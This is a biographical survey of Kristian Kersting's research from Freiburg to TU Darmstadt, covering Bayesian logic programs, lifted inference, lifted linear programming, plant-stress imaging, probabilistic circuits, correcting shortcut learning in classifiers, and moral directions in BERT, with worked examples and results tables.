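# Kristian Kersting: research and career from Freiburg to TU Darmstadt and hessian.AI

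## Freiburg: joining logic and probability in a doctoral thesis

Kristian Kersting is a German computer scientist and full professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt, where he heads the Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Lab. He also co-directs the Hessian Center for Artificial Intelligence (hessian.AI), a research centre shared by universities in the state of Hesse, and leads a department of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). His field is statistical relational learning, which is machine learning that handles both uncertainty and the relations among objects. It is also known by the wider name "statistical relational AI".

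On his Darmstadt page Kersting lists these posts:

- 2000–2006: doctoral student, University of Freiburg
- 2007: postdoctoral associate, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT)
- 2008–2012: research group leader, Fraunhofer IAIS
- 2012–2013: junior professor, Faculty of Agriculture, University of Bonn
- 2013–2017: associate professor for data mining, TU Dortmund
- 2017–2019: professor for machine learning, TU Darmstadt
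- 2019 to today: full professor for artificial intelligence and machine learning, TU Darmstadt
- 2020 to today: founding co-director, hessian.AI
- 2022 to today: head of the research department on the foundations of systems AI, DFKI, Darmstadt
- 2026–2032: co-spokesperson, Reasonable AI, a Cluster of Excellence of the German Research Foundation

### Two halves of a problem

Kersting recalled in AI Matters' *Interview with Kristian Kersting* that he first studied AI in depth in Bernhard Nebel's course at Freiburg. He then joined the group of Luc De Raedt, who supervised his diploma thesis and doctorate. De Raedt worked on inductive logic programming, the learning of general logical rules from examples and background knowledge.

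One task in chemistry is to find out which molecules cause mutations, using a long list of facts about their atoms and bonds as background knowledge. De Raedt and Kersting's *Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming* (2004) gives an example of a rule that a system can learn from such facts, which is that a molecule is mutagenic if it contains a nitro group and its logP value, a measure of how much better it dissolves in fat than in water, is above 1. The rule uses a variable in place of a molecule's name, so it applies to molecules of any size, including untested ones. But a molecule either meets the rule or doesn't, with no degrees in between. Molecule 225 in the paper's example meets it with a logP value of 1.01, but would not have met it at 0.99.

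Bayesian networks have the opposite strengths. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables in which each variable has a probability table that depends on its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. Multiply the matching table entries together and the result is the probability of any complete state of affairs:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

From this one can calculate the probability of any variable in the graph given any others, such as the probability of a disease given two symptoms. But someone has to fix the variables in advance. Kersting and De Raedt, in *Bayesian Logic Programs* (2001), used computer networks as their example. Two office networks may follow the same regularities, yet each needs its own Bayesian network, and someone has to redraw the graph whenever a technician adds a machine. The formalism has no way to express what all office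 networks have in common.

### Rules that generate a network

A Bayesian logic program is a set of logical rules with probability tables that generates a Bayesian network for any given set of objects. Bayesian logic programs were the subject and title of Kersting's diploma thesis of May 2000, and his doctoral thesis built on that work.

Kersting and De Raedt, in *Bayesian Logic Programming*, explain it with the inheritance of blood types. Every person carries two copies of the gene, one from the mother (mc) and one from the father (pc), and each copy is of type a, b or o. The two copies together settle the blood type (bt). With the names of the family relations written out, three rules cover everybody:

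```
mc(X) | mother(Y,X), mc(Y), pc(Y)
pc(X) | father(Y,X), mc(Y), pc(Y)
bt(X) | mc(X), pc(X)
```

The bar means "depends on", so under the first rule, the copy X inherits from the mother, Y, depends on the two copies Y carries. Each rule has one table. The table for blood type has nine rows, one for each pairing of a, b and o, and each row gives the chances of A, B, AB and O.

The rules produce a network only when facts about particular people are added. Here, Ann is Dorothy's mother and Brian is her father. Ann and Brian's own parents are outside the model, so Ann and Brian's gene copies get starting probabilities. The program substitutes the names for X and Y in every way that the facts support. Each resulting expression, such as bt(dorothy), becomes a random variable, with arrows from the expressions on the right of its rule and a copy of that rule's table. This family's network has nine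 variables, three for each person, plus the two family relations, which are fixed as true.

The numbers printed in the chapter are only illustrative. If Ann has b on one copy and a on the other, for instance, Dorothy gets the b with probability 0.98. Put Mendel's rule in instead, so that a parent passes on either copy with probability 1/2, and suppose that Ann carries a and o while Brian carries b and o. The network then gives:

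| From Ann | From Brian | Dorothy's blood type | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | AB | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
| a | o | A | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
| o | b | B | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
| o | o | O | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |

Adding a brother for Dorothy requires two more family facts and increases the network from nine variables to twelve. The number of parameters stays the same because the brother's variables use the same three tables.

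The brother's blood type is also evidence about Dorothy's. If nobody has tested the parents, and each of their gene copies has the chapter's starting probabilities of 0.38 for a, 0.12 for b and 0.50 for o, Dorothy has type O with probability 1/4. If a test then shows that her brother is type O, both parents must carry at least one o, and the chance that Ann passes an o to Dorothy rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Half the time Ann passes on the same o she gave the brother, and half the time she passes on her other copy, which is o with probability 1/2. The same goes for Brian, so Dorothy's chance of type O rises to 9/16. This inference needs no rule about siblings because it follows from the network that the three rules generate.

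Several rules often have the same head, the part to the left of the bar. For example, fever may depend on a cold, on flu or on malaria, and the modeller can write a short rule with its own table for each. A patient with both a cold and flu then matches two tables, and neither gives the probability of fever for the two illnesses together. The modeller therefore attaches a combining rule, a function that turns several tables into one. A common choice is "noisy or", which treats the causes as independent. If a cold alone causes fever with probability 0.4 and flu alone with probability 0.8, the two together cause it with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.88. Another option is to summarise first and attach the probabilities afterwards. In a model of a university, a student's rank can depend on the average of the grades, however many courses the student has taken.

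The other restriction is that no variable may depend on itself, even indirectly, because the product formula above only defines a probability distribution when the arrows form no cycles. Kersting and De Raedt prove that a program specifies exactly one distribution if its network has no cycles, is not empty, and gives each variable only finitely many ancestors. Family trees meet these conditions automatically, but other subjects do not. In the chapter's opening example, the location of a gene's product in the cell depends on where the products of interacting genes are. Interaction normally goes both ways, so writing this directly as a rule makes genes A and B depend on each other, and the modeller has to break the loop by hand.

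The program learns both the tables and the rules. When the rules are fixed, it estimates the tables from data. Sharing tables helps here because every child in every family counts as one more trial for the same table. Where observations are missing, the expectation-maximisation algorithm estimates them from the current tables, recounts, and repeats until the tables settle. To learn the rules, the program adds a condition to a rule or deletes one, re-estimates the tables, and keeps the change if the data become more probable. It rejects any candidate that produces a cycle.

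### Neighbours, and what the approach could not do cheaply

Kersting was not the first to try this. *Interpreting Bayesian Logic Programs* (2000), by Kersting, De Raedt and Kramer, describes their formalism as "basically a simplification and reformulation" of Ngo and Haddawy's probabilistic logic programs. In the older system, an expression stands for one state of a variable, such as "the neighbourhood is average", and the user must add constraints to stop a neighbourhood from being both average and bad. Kersting and De Raedt let the expression stand for the variable itself. They say this makes building the network exponentially faster, because the system no longer needs a separate proof for every combination of states.

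Probabilistic relational models, which Daphne Koller and colleagues developed in the same years, start from database tables. The random variables are attributes of the entries, such as a student's grade, and the relations between entries are simply true or false. Kersting and De Raedt show how to rewrite such a model as a Bayesian logic program. Not every Bayesian logic program can be rewritten as a probabilistic relational model, because the program's rules have the full power of a programming language. That power also means that, for unrestricted programs, no procedure can always decide whether something follows from the rules.

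Markov logic networks, which Domingos and Richardson introduced in 2004, instead attach a weight to each logical formula. The greater the total weight of the formulas that are true in a possible world, the more probable that world is. The networks have no arrows, so they don't need to forbid cycles and can easily represent mutual influence between genes or friends. But the weights are harder to interpret, because the effect of each one depends on all the other formulas in the model. The tables in a Bayesian logic program contain probabilities, which a geneticist can check against a textbook.

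Bayesian logic programs needed a lot of computation to answer questions about many objects. The rules are compact, but the calculation takes place in the network they generate, where each person has separate variables. Kersting and De Raedt reduced the computation by building only the part of the network relevant to the question. To find Brian's blood type with no other evidence, the system needs three variables and can ignore Dorothy. But a question involving a thousand related people still requires thousands of variables, even if many of those people are interchangeable. Learning multiplies the computation, because each candidate set of rules requires a new round of these calculations. Lifted inference, which Kersting took up after Freiburg, is designed to reduce this redundant computation.

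### The rest of the thesis

The thesis covers more than Bayesian logic programs. Kersting (2006) outlines it in a two-page summary, *An inductive logic programming approach to statistical relational learning*. The thesis begins with a general framework that adds probabilities to inductive logic programming, then turns to networks with objects and relations, and then to time, decisions and similarity measures. In the general framework, the rules give each example a probability instead of simply covering it or not, and the learner looks for the rules that make the examples as probable as possible.

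One contribution concerns the examples given to the learner. In the usual settings, an example is either a single fact, which carries very little information, or a complete description of a situation, which is often impossible to obtain. Learning from proofs falls between the two, using as its example a fact together with the chain of rule applications that establishes it. De Raedt and Kersting point out that linguists already had such data in collections of parsed sentences. The parse tree of "the turtles sleep" proves, by the rules of a small grammar, that these words form a sentence. A learner can collect the individual steps from many trees and merge similar ones into general rules, as long as the original trees remain valid proofs. In 2004 this was still a sketch, and the two wrote that such techniques needed more work to become as usable as the established ones.

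Logical hidden Markov models apply logic and probability to events over time. An ordinary hidden Markov model explains a sequence of symbols by a sequence of unseen states, each of which depends on the one before. In *Logical Hidden Markov Models*, Kersting, De Raedt and Raiko (2006) replaced these unstructured symbols with logical expressions that can share variables. In a log of computer commands, for example, a single transition can represent a user creating a directory of any name and then moving into it. They tested whether sharing variables helps by using 283 command sequences from computer scientists, leaving out one sequence at a time. The model with shared variables gave the left-out sequence a higher probability than the model without them in about 82% of cases.

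The harder test was to assign proteins to one of five folds, which are groups based on three-dimensional shape. The model used the order of each protein's helices and strands, along with the type or orientation and the length of each piece. On 816 sequences from a public protein database, it got 76% right in ten-fold cross-validation, which tests the model on each tenth of the data after training it on the other nine tenths. Always guessing the most common fold would have scored 36%. Closely related proteins can make this task too easy, so Kersting and colleagues repeated the test on 523 sequences that were less than 40% identical to one another. Accuracy fell only to 73%.

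The result is good, but no rival method was tested on the same sequences. The nearest comparison is with earlier work, in which a logical hidden Markov model reached 74%, without cross-validation, against 75% for Progol, an established inductive logic programming system. The logical model's advantage in size is much clearer. It had 295 parameters, while an ordinary hidden Markov model that kept the same detail would have needed more than 65,200, far too many to estimate from 816 proteins.

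Relational Fisher kernels use such models in a different kind of classifier, the support vector machine. It draws a boundary between classes using a kernel, which measures the similarity between two examples. The Fisher kernel is based on how the parameters of a trained probability model would have to change to fit each example better. Two sequences are similar if they would change the parameters in the same direction. In *Fisher Kernels for Logical Sequences*, Kersting and Gärtner (2004) worked out how to compute this kernel for logical hidden Markov models, which extended the method to structured sequences. In their experiments, the kernel improved classification considerably.

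The last piece deals with action. A Markov decision process describes an agent that chooses actions, moves between states with certain probabilities and collects rewards. Standard methods list the states one by one, which soon becomes impractical. Ten labelled blocks on a table, for example, can form nearly 59 million arrangements of stacks. In Kersting's Markov decision programs, one abstract state can represent every arrangement in which, say, some block lies free on top of a stack, so the agent learns one value for all of them. He tested the idea in this blocks world, a standard toy problem, so it remains unclear how well it would work on a messier one.

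### Readers, funding and an award

Wolfram Burgard, a Freiburg roboticist, was the second reader of Kersting's diploma thesis. The two later published together on navigation rules that a robot can carry over from one environment to another and on classifying points in 3D scans. Stephen Muggleton of Imperial College London, who had built Progol, was the reader of the doctoral thesis.

Much of the work was part of two European Union projects, APrIL I and II (Application of Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming). In a CV he wrote at MIT in July 2007, Kersting puts their combined budget at about 1.6 million euros and says he helped write the proposals and organise the projects. He dates his doctorate there to April 2006, but the computer science bibliography dblp lists the thesis under 2005.

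Muggleton also wrote the preface when IOS Press published the thesis as a book in 2006. He called it "a remarkable and outstanding piece of work" and credited Kersting with results at the core of a new research area. Muggleton had examined the thesis, and it extended his own field, so his praise is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be. The European Coordinating Committee for Artificial Intelligence (ECCAI, now EurAI) also gave Kersting its dissertation award for 2006, which he describes as the prize for the best AI thesis in Europe. According to ECCAI's *2006 AI Dissertation Award* notice, the award came with 1,500 euros, including travel costs, and he received it in Leuven on 24 August 2007, after he had moved to MIT.

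## MIT to Dortmund: faster inference and plant research

Kersting spent February to November 2007 at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. His supervisor was Leslie Kaelbling, who works on planning and learning for robots, and he also worked with Josh Tenenbaum and Nicholas Roy. He worked on a cognitive architecture, a general design for an intelligent system. In his CV from that year, he names the intended application as software secretaries that would learn their bosses' habits and carry out their wishes automatically. In December he went to KU Leuven in Belgium as a visiting postdoc, on a fellowship from the Flemish research foundation FWO, to work on learning from graphs and other structured data.

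In 2008 Kersting won a five-year, 2.5-million-euro Attract grant from Fraunhofer, a German organisation for applied research. The grant paid for him to build a junior research group at Fraunhofer's institute IAIS in Sankt Augustin, near Bonn. According to his archived Dortmund page, he also taught at the University of Bonn during this time. In 2012 Bonn's Faculty of Agriculture made him junior professor for spatio-temporal patterns in agriculture, and his group published two drought studies with Bonn crop scientists. In 2013 he became associate professor for data mining at TU Dortmund.

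### Lifted inference

Lifted inference computes probabilities for groups of interchangeable objects at once, which reduces the repeated computation that slowed Bayesian logic programs. According to *Towards Completely Lifted Search-based Probabilistic Inference* (2011), David Poole first proposed the general problem in 2003.

Kersting's first contribution came from his stay at MIT. *Lifted Probabilistic Inference with Counting Formulas* (2008), which he wrote with Kaelbling, Brian Milch, Luke Zettlemoyer and Michael Haimes, deals with cases where only the number of objects in each state matters. If each of a hundred people is either ill or healthy, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, but the number of ill people has only 101 possible values, so a table indexed by that number is small enough to calculate with.

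This method gives exact answers. In *Counting Belief Propagation*, however, Kersting, Ahmadi and Natarajan (2009) wrote that exact lifted methods were complicated and that researchers had so far applied them only to small artificial problems. They took a simpler approach, starting from belief propagation, a standard algorithm that is exact on some models and approximate on others.

Belief propagation works on a factor graph, which links variables to factors. A factor is a table that gives a number to each combination of values of the variables it links. Messages pass along the links in both directions. Each message is a list of numbers, one for each value of the variable, that sums up the evidence on the sender's side. Multiplying all the messages that reach a variable, then scaling the results to add up to one, gives the variable's probabilities. When a variable sends a message to a factor,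 it multiplies the messages from its other factors, leaving out the recipient's own so that no evidence counts twice.

Suppose that 100 people drink from one well, which is as likely to be contaminated as clean. A person falls ill with probability 0.05 if the well is contaminated and 0.01 if it is clean, independently of the others. The graph has one variable for the well, one for each person, and 100 identical factors in between. If a doctor finds all 100 people healthy, every factor sends the well the same message: 0.95 for "contaminated" and 0.99 for "clean". Ordinary belief propagation computes this message 100 times. Counting belief propagation computes it once and raises it to the power of 100:

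contaminated : clean = 0.95¹⁰⁰ : 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0059 : 0.366

The probability of contamination is therefore about 1.6%. The message from the well back to any one person's factor uses the power of 99 because it leaves out that person's evidence. Each person's factor has two links with a message in each direction, so the ordinary algorithm computes 400 messages and the counting version only four.

If three of the 100 people are ill, they form a second group with its own message, 0.05 for "contaminated" and 0.01 for "clean". The number of messages rises from four to eight:

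| Doctor's findings | Contaminated | Clean | Probability of contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 healthy | 0.95¹⁰⁰ | 0.99¹⁰⁰ | 1.6% |
| 97 healthy, 3 ill | 0.95⁹⁷ × 0.05³ | 0.99⁹⁷ × 0.01³ | 70% |

In a larger model the groups are harder to see, so the algorithm finds them by colouring the graph. Each variable starts with one of three colours, for known true, known false or unknown, and factors with identical tables share a colour. For each factor, the algorithm lists the colours of its variables and adds the factor's own colour. It then gathers, for each variable, the lists from its factors. Variables with the same lists get the same new colour, and the procedure repeats until no group splits. Kersting and colleagues prove that belief propagation on the resulting compressed graph gives the same results as on the full one.

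How much computation this saves depends on the symmetry that remains after evidence is added. Take 100 people in a ring, each of whom influences both neighbours in the same way. With no evidence, they are all alike and form one group. If one person is known to be ill, the others differ by their distance from that person, and there are 51 groups. If a second person, not directly opposite the first, is known to be healthy, all 100 people are different and grouping saves nothing. The same happens without any evidence if each person has a different table, for instance because their ages differ.

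The experiments show the same range. One task was to estimate how many solutions a logical formula has by running belief propagation, fixing one variable and repeating. On a formula for constructing Latin squares, which are grids like a sudoku without the boxes, counting belief propagation sent 162 times fewer messages in the first round. Over the whole run it saved only 44.6% of the messages, probably because each fixed variable breaks some of the symmetry. On a circuit design problem it saved 70.2% of the messages over the whole run but was only about twice as fast. On a randomly generated formula it found nothing to group, and the search for groups made it slightly slower.

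Pedro Domingos and Parag Singla had published a lifted form of belief propagation in 2008, and Kersting and his co-authors say their work grew out of studying it. The earlier method needs a model written in logic, whereas counting belief propagation accepts any factor graph.

Neither method removes belief propagation's own weakness. The algorithm is exact when the graph has no loops, as in the well example, but with loops it may give a wrong answer or never settle on one. *Towards Completely Lifted Search-based Probabilistic Inference* points out that the lifted versions ignore dependence among the objects, which an exact method has to take into account. Grouping speeds up the approximation but does not make it more accurate. Later work still cites the method, including *Lifting Factor Graphs with Some Unknown Factors* (2024).

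### Smaller linear programs

A linear program is the problem of finding values for a set of variables that minimise a weighted sum of them, subject to limits on other weighted sums of the same variables. Companies use linear programs to allocate resources, and many machine learning methods solve them as an intermediate step. Mladenov, Ahmadi and Kersting (2012) showed in *Lifted Linear Programming* that symmetry can shrink these problems too. Martin Mladenov was a doctoral student in Kersting's group.

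Imagine a museum with four corridors that form a square. Guards stand at the corners, and each corridor needs at least one full-time post in total between its two ends. Part-time posts count as fractions. With a, b, c and d for the posts at the four corners, the museum has to minimise a + b + c + d subject to four constraints:

a + b ≥ 1, b + c ≥ 1, c + d ≥ 1, d + a ≥ 1

The corners are interchangeable, so one variable x can replace all four, and one constraint is enough. The problem is now to minimise 4x subject to 2x ≥ 1, which gives half a post at each corner and two posts in total. Full-time guards at two opposite corners would also add up to two posts, so the small program does not find every best solution. It always finds one, because the average of several best solutions to a linear program is also a best solution.

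Exact symmetries, or automorphisms, are ways of reordering the variables and constraints that leave the program unchanged. They can take a long time to find. Grohe, Mladenov and colleagues (2013), in *Dimension Reduction via Colour Refinement*, a paper that Kersting co-wrote, showed that a weaker kind of symmetry is enough. If A is the table of coefficients, a fractional automorphism is a pair of matrices X and Y with

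XA = AY

where all entries of X and Y are zero or more and every row and column adds up to one. In an exact automorphism each entry is 0 or 1, so each variable moves to one new place. A fractional automorphism can spread a variable over several places. The costs and the limits in the constraints must stay the same as well.

These looser symmetries correspond to groups that a colouring procedure like the one above can find. Two constraints belong together if their coefficients have the same sum over each group of variables, and variables are grouped in the same way by their sums over each group of constraints. The running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the program. Any standard solver can then solve the reduced program, and a simple multiplication turns its solution into one for the original.

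The team tested this on a public collection of symmetric problems from areas such as coding theory. Solving all of them directly took 38 seconds. Reducing them by exact symmetry and then solving them took 89 seconds, because the search for symmetries was very slow in a few cases. Using colour refinement for the reduction cut the total to 2 seconds, 19 times faster than solving them directly. These problems suited the method, since the collection exists for research on symmetry, and Grohe and colleagues acknowledge that not every linear program has the regularities the method needs.

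Another test used a model of smoking habits among 12 people in which everyone has three friends but no two people have exactly interchangeable positions. Exact symmetry reduced the program's size only from 1,710 to 1,590, while the looser symmetry found by colour refinement reduced it to 46.

In *Relational Linear Programs* (2014), Kersting, Mladenov and Tokmakov connected this to the idea behind the Freiburg thesis. Their language lets a user write the objective and constraints as general rules about objects and relations. For example, the user can add a rule that friends tend to belong to the same class without listing every pair of friends. Given facts about particular people, the system generates the linear program, shrinks it and passes it to a solver. In *Lifted Inference for Convex Quadratic Programs* (2017), Mladenov, Kleinhans and Kersting extended the reduction to problems with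 squared terms. Kersting told AI Matters in 2018 that the work with Mladenov was one of the two achievements he was proudest of. He compared it to a compiler's optimisation setting, which a programmer switches on to make the same program run faster.

### Plant stress in hyperspectral images

The other achievement was research with biologists on how plants react to stress. An ordinary camera records three colours, while a hyperspectral camera records how strongly each point on a leaf reflects light at many wavelengths, including some invisible to people. Disease and drought change a leaf's pigments, structure and water content, which changes how it reflects light. The amount of data makes analysis difficult, and the results also have to make sense to a plant scientist.

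In *Plant Phenotyping using Probabilistic Topic Models* (2016), Wahabzada, Mahlein and colleagues studied three fungal diseases of barley leaves: powdery mildew, net blotch and brown rust. They infected the leaves and photographed them every other day at wavelengths from 400 to 1,000 nanometres, producing about 10 million pixels and 2 billion measurements.

Their method came from text analysis. A topic model finds groups of words, called topics, that tend to occur together in a collection of documents, and it treats each document as a mixture of topics. In Wikipedia articles, one topic might contain words about music and another words about education. The team treated each pixel as a document whose "words" were pairs of a wavelength and a reflectance value. They ran the model separately for each disease with 25 topics, which took about an hour and a half on a standard six-core computer. The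 model also accounted for the relationship between nearby wavelengths. Without this, the topics mostly described healthy tissue and missed the variation among diseased spots.

The researchers then labelled the topics by hand, using the literature on each disease. Some topics matched healthy tissue, and others matched the edge of a mildew spot or the release of spores. They counted a pixel as diseased if its disease topics had a combined probability above 0.25. After 14 days, powdery mildew covered more of the leaf than the other two diseases. In brown rust, the topics for spore release became more prominent from day 10, when the spores break through the leaf surface.

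Nobody had labelled the individual pixels in advance, so the topics were checked mainly against known biology. They agreed with it, but this does not give an error rate that a farmer or breeder could rely on, and Wahabzada and colleagues left field tests for later. The 2016 topics for healthy tissue centred on light near 550 nanometres, which depends on chlorophyll. *VNIR Hyperspectral Signatures and Machine Learning for Early Detection and Classification* (2026) provides some independent support, listing 520 to 560 nanometres among the most useful ranges for diagnosing barley diseases.

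Kersting, Xu and colleagues had earlier predicted drought stress well before it was visible to the eye, in *Pre-Symptomatic Prediction of Plant Drought Stress Using Dirichlet-Aggregation Regression on Hyperspectral Images* (2012). Also in 2012, Römer, Wahabzada and colleagues studied barley in pots and corn in the field for *Early drought stress detection in cereals*. They picked out a few extreme spectra and described all the others as mixtures of these. This method detected drought significantly better than a combination of established vegetation indices, which are formulas based on a few wavelengths.

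A journal rejected the plant project's first submission. Kersting told AI Matters that he was disappointed until one of the biologists said his research had helped them a lot. He said this was what made him proud. He did not name the paper. The Darmstadt lab later returned to plant images to examine what its classifiers had learned.

### Books and collaborators

Sriraam Natarajan, a co-author of counting belief propagation, became one of Kersting's most regular collaborators. In 2010 the two founded the workshop series on statistical relational AI with Kaelbling, Stuart Russell and others. They wrote the textbook *Statistical Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2016) with Luc De Raedt and David Poole. It covers how to represent objects, relations and uncertainty together, and how to reason and learn with such models. After moving to Darmstadt, Kersting edited *An Introduction to Lifted Probabilistic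 Inference* (MIT Press, 2021) with Natarajan, Poole and Guy Van den Broeck. It brings together the exact and approximate methods developed since Poole's 2003 proposal.

Christian Bauckhage of Fraunhofer IAIS worked on the plant studies and applied similar data analysis to people's behaviour. He and Kersting wrote *Collective Attention on the Web* (2016), about why interest in memes and viral videos rises quickly and then declines slowly. With Katharina Morik in Dortmund and Jörg Lässig, Kersting edited *Computational Sustainability* (2016), on uses of computing in areas such as energy, food and water supply. He and Morik also worked with journalism researchers to analyse news coverage. Kersting moved to TU Darmstadt on 1 May 2017, while still teaching a course in Dortmund.

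## The Darmstadt lab: research and recognition

Kersting came to TU Darmstadt as professor for machine learning and became full professor in 2019. He also belongs to the university's Centre for Cognitive Science, as does the psychologist Constantin Rothkopf, one of his regular co-authors. Kersting writes on his Darmstadt page that his Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Lab aims to make computers learn about the world as rapidly and flexibly as people do.

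According to idw's *TU takes part in 36. International Conference on Machine Learning 2019* (2019), Kersting also initiated AI•DA (Artificial Intelligence at TU Darmstadt). Several research groups use it to coordinate their work. Its deep learning course supported CrazyAra, a program for crazyhouse, a chess variant in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. AI•DA reported in December 2018 that CrazyAra had beaten the 2017 crazyhouse world champion.

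### Probabilistic circuits

Kersting told AI Matters in 2018 that deep learning could recognise faces and objects but lacked the flexible intelligence that people bring to new problems. His group was working on sum-product networks, deep models that also quantify uncertainty, and wanted to combine them with probabilistic and logical programming languages. Sum-product networks are one kind of probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that represents a probability distribution and lets users compute certain properties of it exactly and quickly.

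A very small circuit can describe whether a leaf has spots and whether it is yellow. Suppose that there are two types of leaf, with these made-up probabilities:

| Type of leaf | Share of all leaves | Spots | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Within each type, spots and colour are independent, so the circuit multiplies their probabilities. It then adds up the two types, weighted by their shares:

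P(spots and yellow) = 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.176

To get the probability of spots whatever the colour, one puts 1 in place of both colour probabilities, because "yellow" and "not yellow" together cover every case:

P(spots) = 0.3 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.34

Dividing the first result by the second gives a probability of about 0.52 that a spotted leaf is yellow, compared with 0.32 for a leaf about which nothing is known.

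Larger circuits have many layers of sums and products, but the calculation is the same. A full table for 100 yes-or-no variables would have 2¹⁰⁰ entries, but a circuit computes each of these probabilities in one pass through its links. The answers are exact for the distribution the circuit represents, whereas belief propagation can give wrong answers when a graph has loops.

The circuit has to follow two rules for this to work. Each product may only combine parts that share no variables, and each sum may only combine parts that have the same variables. Because of these rules, some distributions need an enormous circuit. Some questions also remain hard, such as finding the most probable state of all the variables together.

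Circuits were also slow in practice, because they consist of many small, irregularly connected operations that run inefficiently on graphics processors. In *Einsum Networks* (2020), Robert Peharz, Kersting and colleagues merged large numbers of sums and products into single operations. Their version ran up to about 100 times faster than earlier ones.

More recently the lab has used circuits to tune other machine learning systems. Engineers must choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far a model's parameters move at each training step. In *Hyperparameter Optimization via Interacting with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025), a circuit models these settings together with the scores they lead to. An engineer who expects a low learning rate to work can make that a condition, and the search then draws its next trials from the circuit under it. Kersting lists a runner-up award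 for the paper at that year's International Conference on Automated Machine Learning.

### Correcting a model through its explanations

The lab also returned to hyperspectral plant images, working again with Anne-Katrin Mahlein, a co-author of the barley study. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues trained neural networks to distinguish healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease. They cut small discs from the leaves, laid them on a nutrient jelly called agar, and photographed them daily for five days.

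The network for hyperspectral images reached 99% balanced accuracy, and the one for ordinary colour images reached 89%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on healthy leaves and on infected ones, so guessing scores 50%. The 99% looked suspicious because only about half of the infected discs had visible spots.

The team therefore made heat maps of the image regions that most influenced each decision. The hyperspectral network relied on the leaf for healthy discs but on the agar for infected ones, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The agar under infected leaves reflected light differently, so the network could give the right answer without using the leaf. Researchers call this "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Such a network would be useless in a field, where there is no agar.

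A plant physiologist looked at the predictions and heat maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. The team turned her judgement into masks that separated leaf from background in each image, then retrained the network. Training adjusts a network's parameters to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Schramowski and colleagues adapted a loss from earlier work by Ross and colleagues, which has three parts:

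loss = error in the answers + λ₁ × (influence of the background)² + λ₂ × (size of the parameters)²

The middle part, the correction, measures how much the answer would change if the network's internal features changed in the background, and penalises the network for that influence. The last part is a standard penalty that keeps the parameters small. The researchers set the weight of each penalty with λ₁ and λ₂.

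After retraining, the hyperspectral network used only the leaf, and often the disease spots themselves. Its accuracy on the original images fell slightly, but those images still contained the agar that gave the answer away. The team had no test images without this problem, so they replaced the background with an average value. The balanced accuracies were:

| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
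|---|---|---|
| Colour, original background | 89% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

In the last row, the uncorrected network does no better than guessing, while the corrected one still gets 82%. That test used altered laboratory images, so it gives little evidence about accuracy in a field. The correction worked less well on colour images, where the network still relied partly on the background. An ordinary camera misses most of the wavelengths that the corrected hyperspectral network relied on.

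The paper presents this as "explanatory interactive learning", in which a model shows an expert its predictions and explanations and the expert corrects them one by one. In the plant experiment, the researchers used the masks to simulate this exchange. The experiment is therefore evidence that the correction works, but it does not show how much effort a real exchange would take.

A second method corrects a model by adding altered copies of images to its training data. Each copy keeps its label, but the irrelevant part is changed at random, so the model learns that this part doesn't matter. The team tried it on pictures of clothing with a small patch in one corner. The patch's shade corresponded to the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without correction, the model got 48% of the test pictures right. Adding one altered copy of each training picture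 raised this to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%.

Both methods assume that the explanations reflect what the model does and that the expert knows which reasons are right. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that neither is certain. The physiologist could rule out the agar, but even an expert can't be sure what a network should rely on in a leaf with no visible symptoms.

They also tested how explanations affect trust by showing 106 people a simulated AI that learned to classify simple patterns. Some participants saw explanations that settled on a wrong rule while the predictions became perfect. These participants trusted the AI less, even though it gave everyone the same answers.

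### Right and wrong in a language model

Patrick Schramowski, the first author of the plant study, also worked on what language models learn about right and wrong. In the *Moral Choice Machine* (2019), Sophie Jentzsch, Schramowski, Rothkopf and Kersting converted sentences into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when the sentences have similar meanings. They measured whether a question such as "Should I kill people?" was closer to a "yes" or a "no" answer. In its press release, TU Darmstadt (2019) compared the method to a microscope for examining the moral values in a collection of texts and how those values change over time.

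Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for a simpler pattern in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They took 54 verbs, from "murder" to "compliment", and put each into ten questions such as "Should I …?" and "Is it okay to …?". They averaged the embeddings for each verb and calculated the line along which the verbs differed most. Verbs like "murder" lay at one end and verbs like "compliment" at the other, so they called the line the model's "moral direction". Any other phrase gets a score from its position along the line:

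score = u · m

Here u is the phrase's embedding and m is the direction of the line. The team scaled the scores to range from −1 (something one should not do) to 1 (something one should do).

The researchers found the direction by starting with verbs that already had a clear moral contrast. It accounted for about 26% of the variation among those verbs. With randomly chosen verbs, the main direction accounted for only about 15%, and its scores matched human opinion moderately or not at all.

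To compare the scores with human opinion, the team put 117 yes-or-no questions to 29 students in Darmstadt and 234 people online. The correlation was 0.78 with the students' answers and 0.79 with the online group's, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is a strong correlation, but it leaves nearly 40% of the variation in people's answers unexplained. Some individual scores show where BERT and people differed:

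| Action | BERT | Students | Online group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
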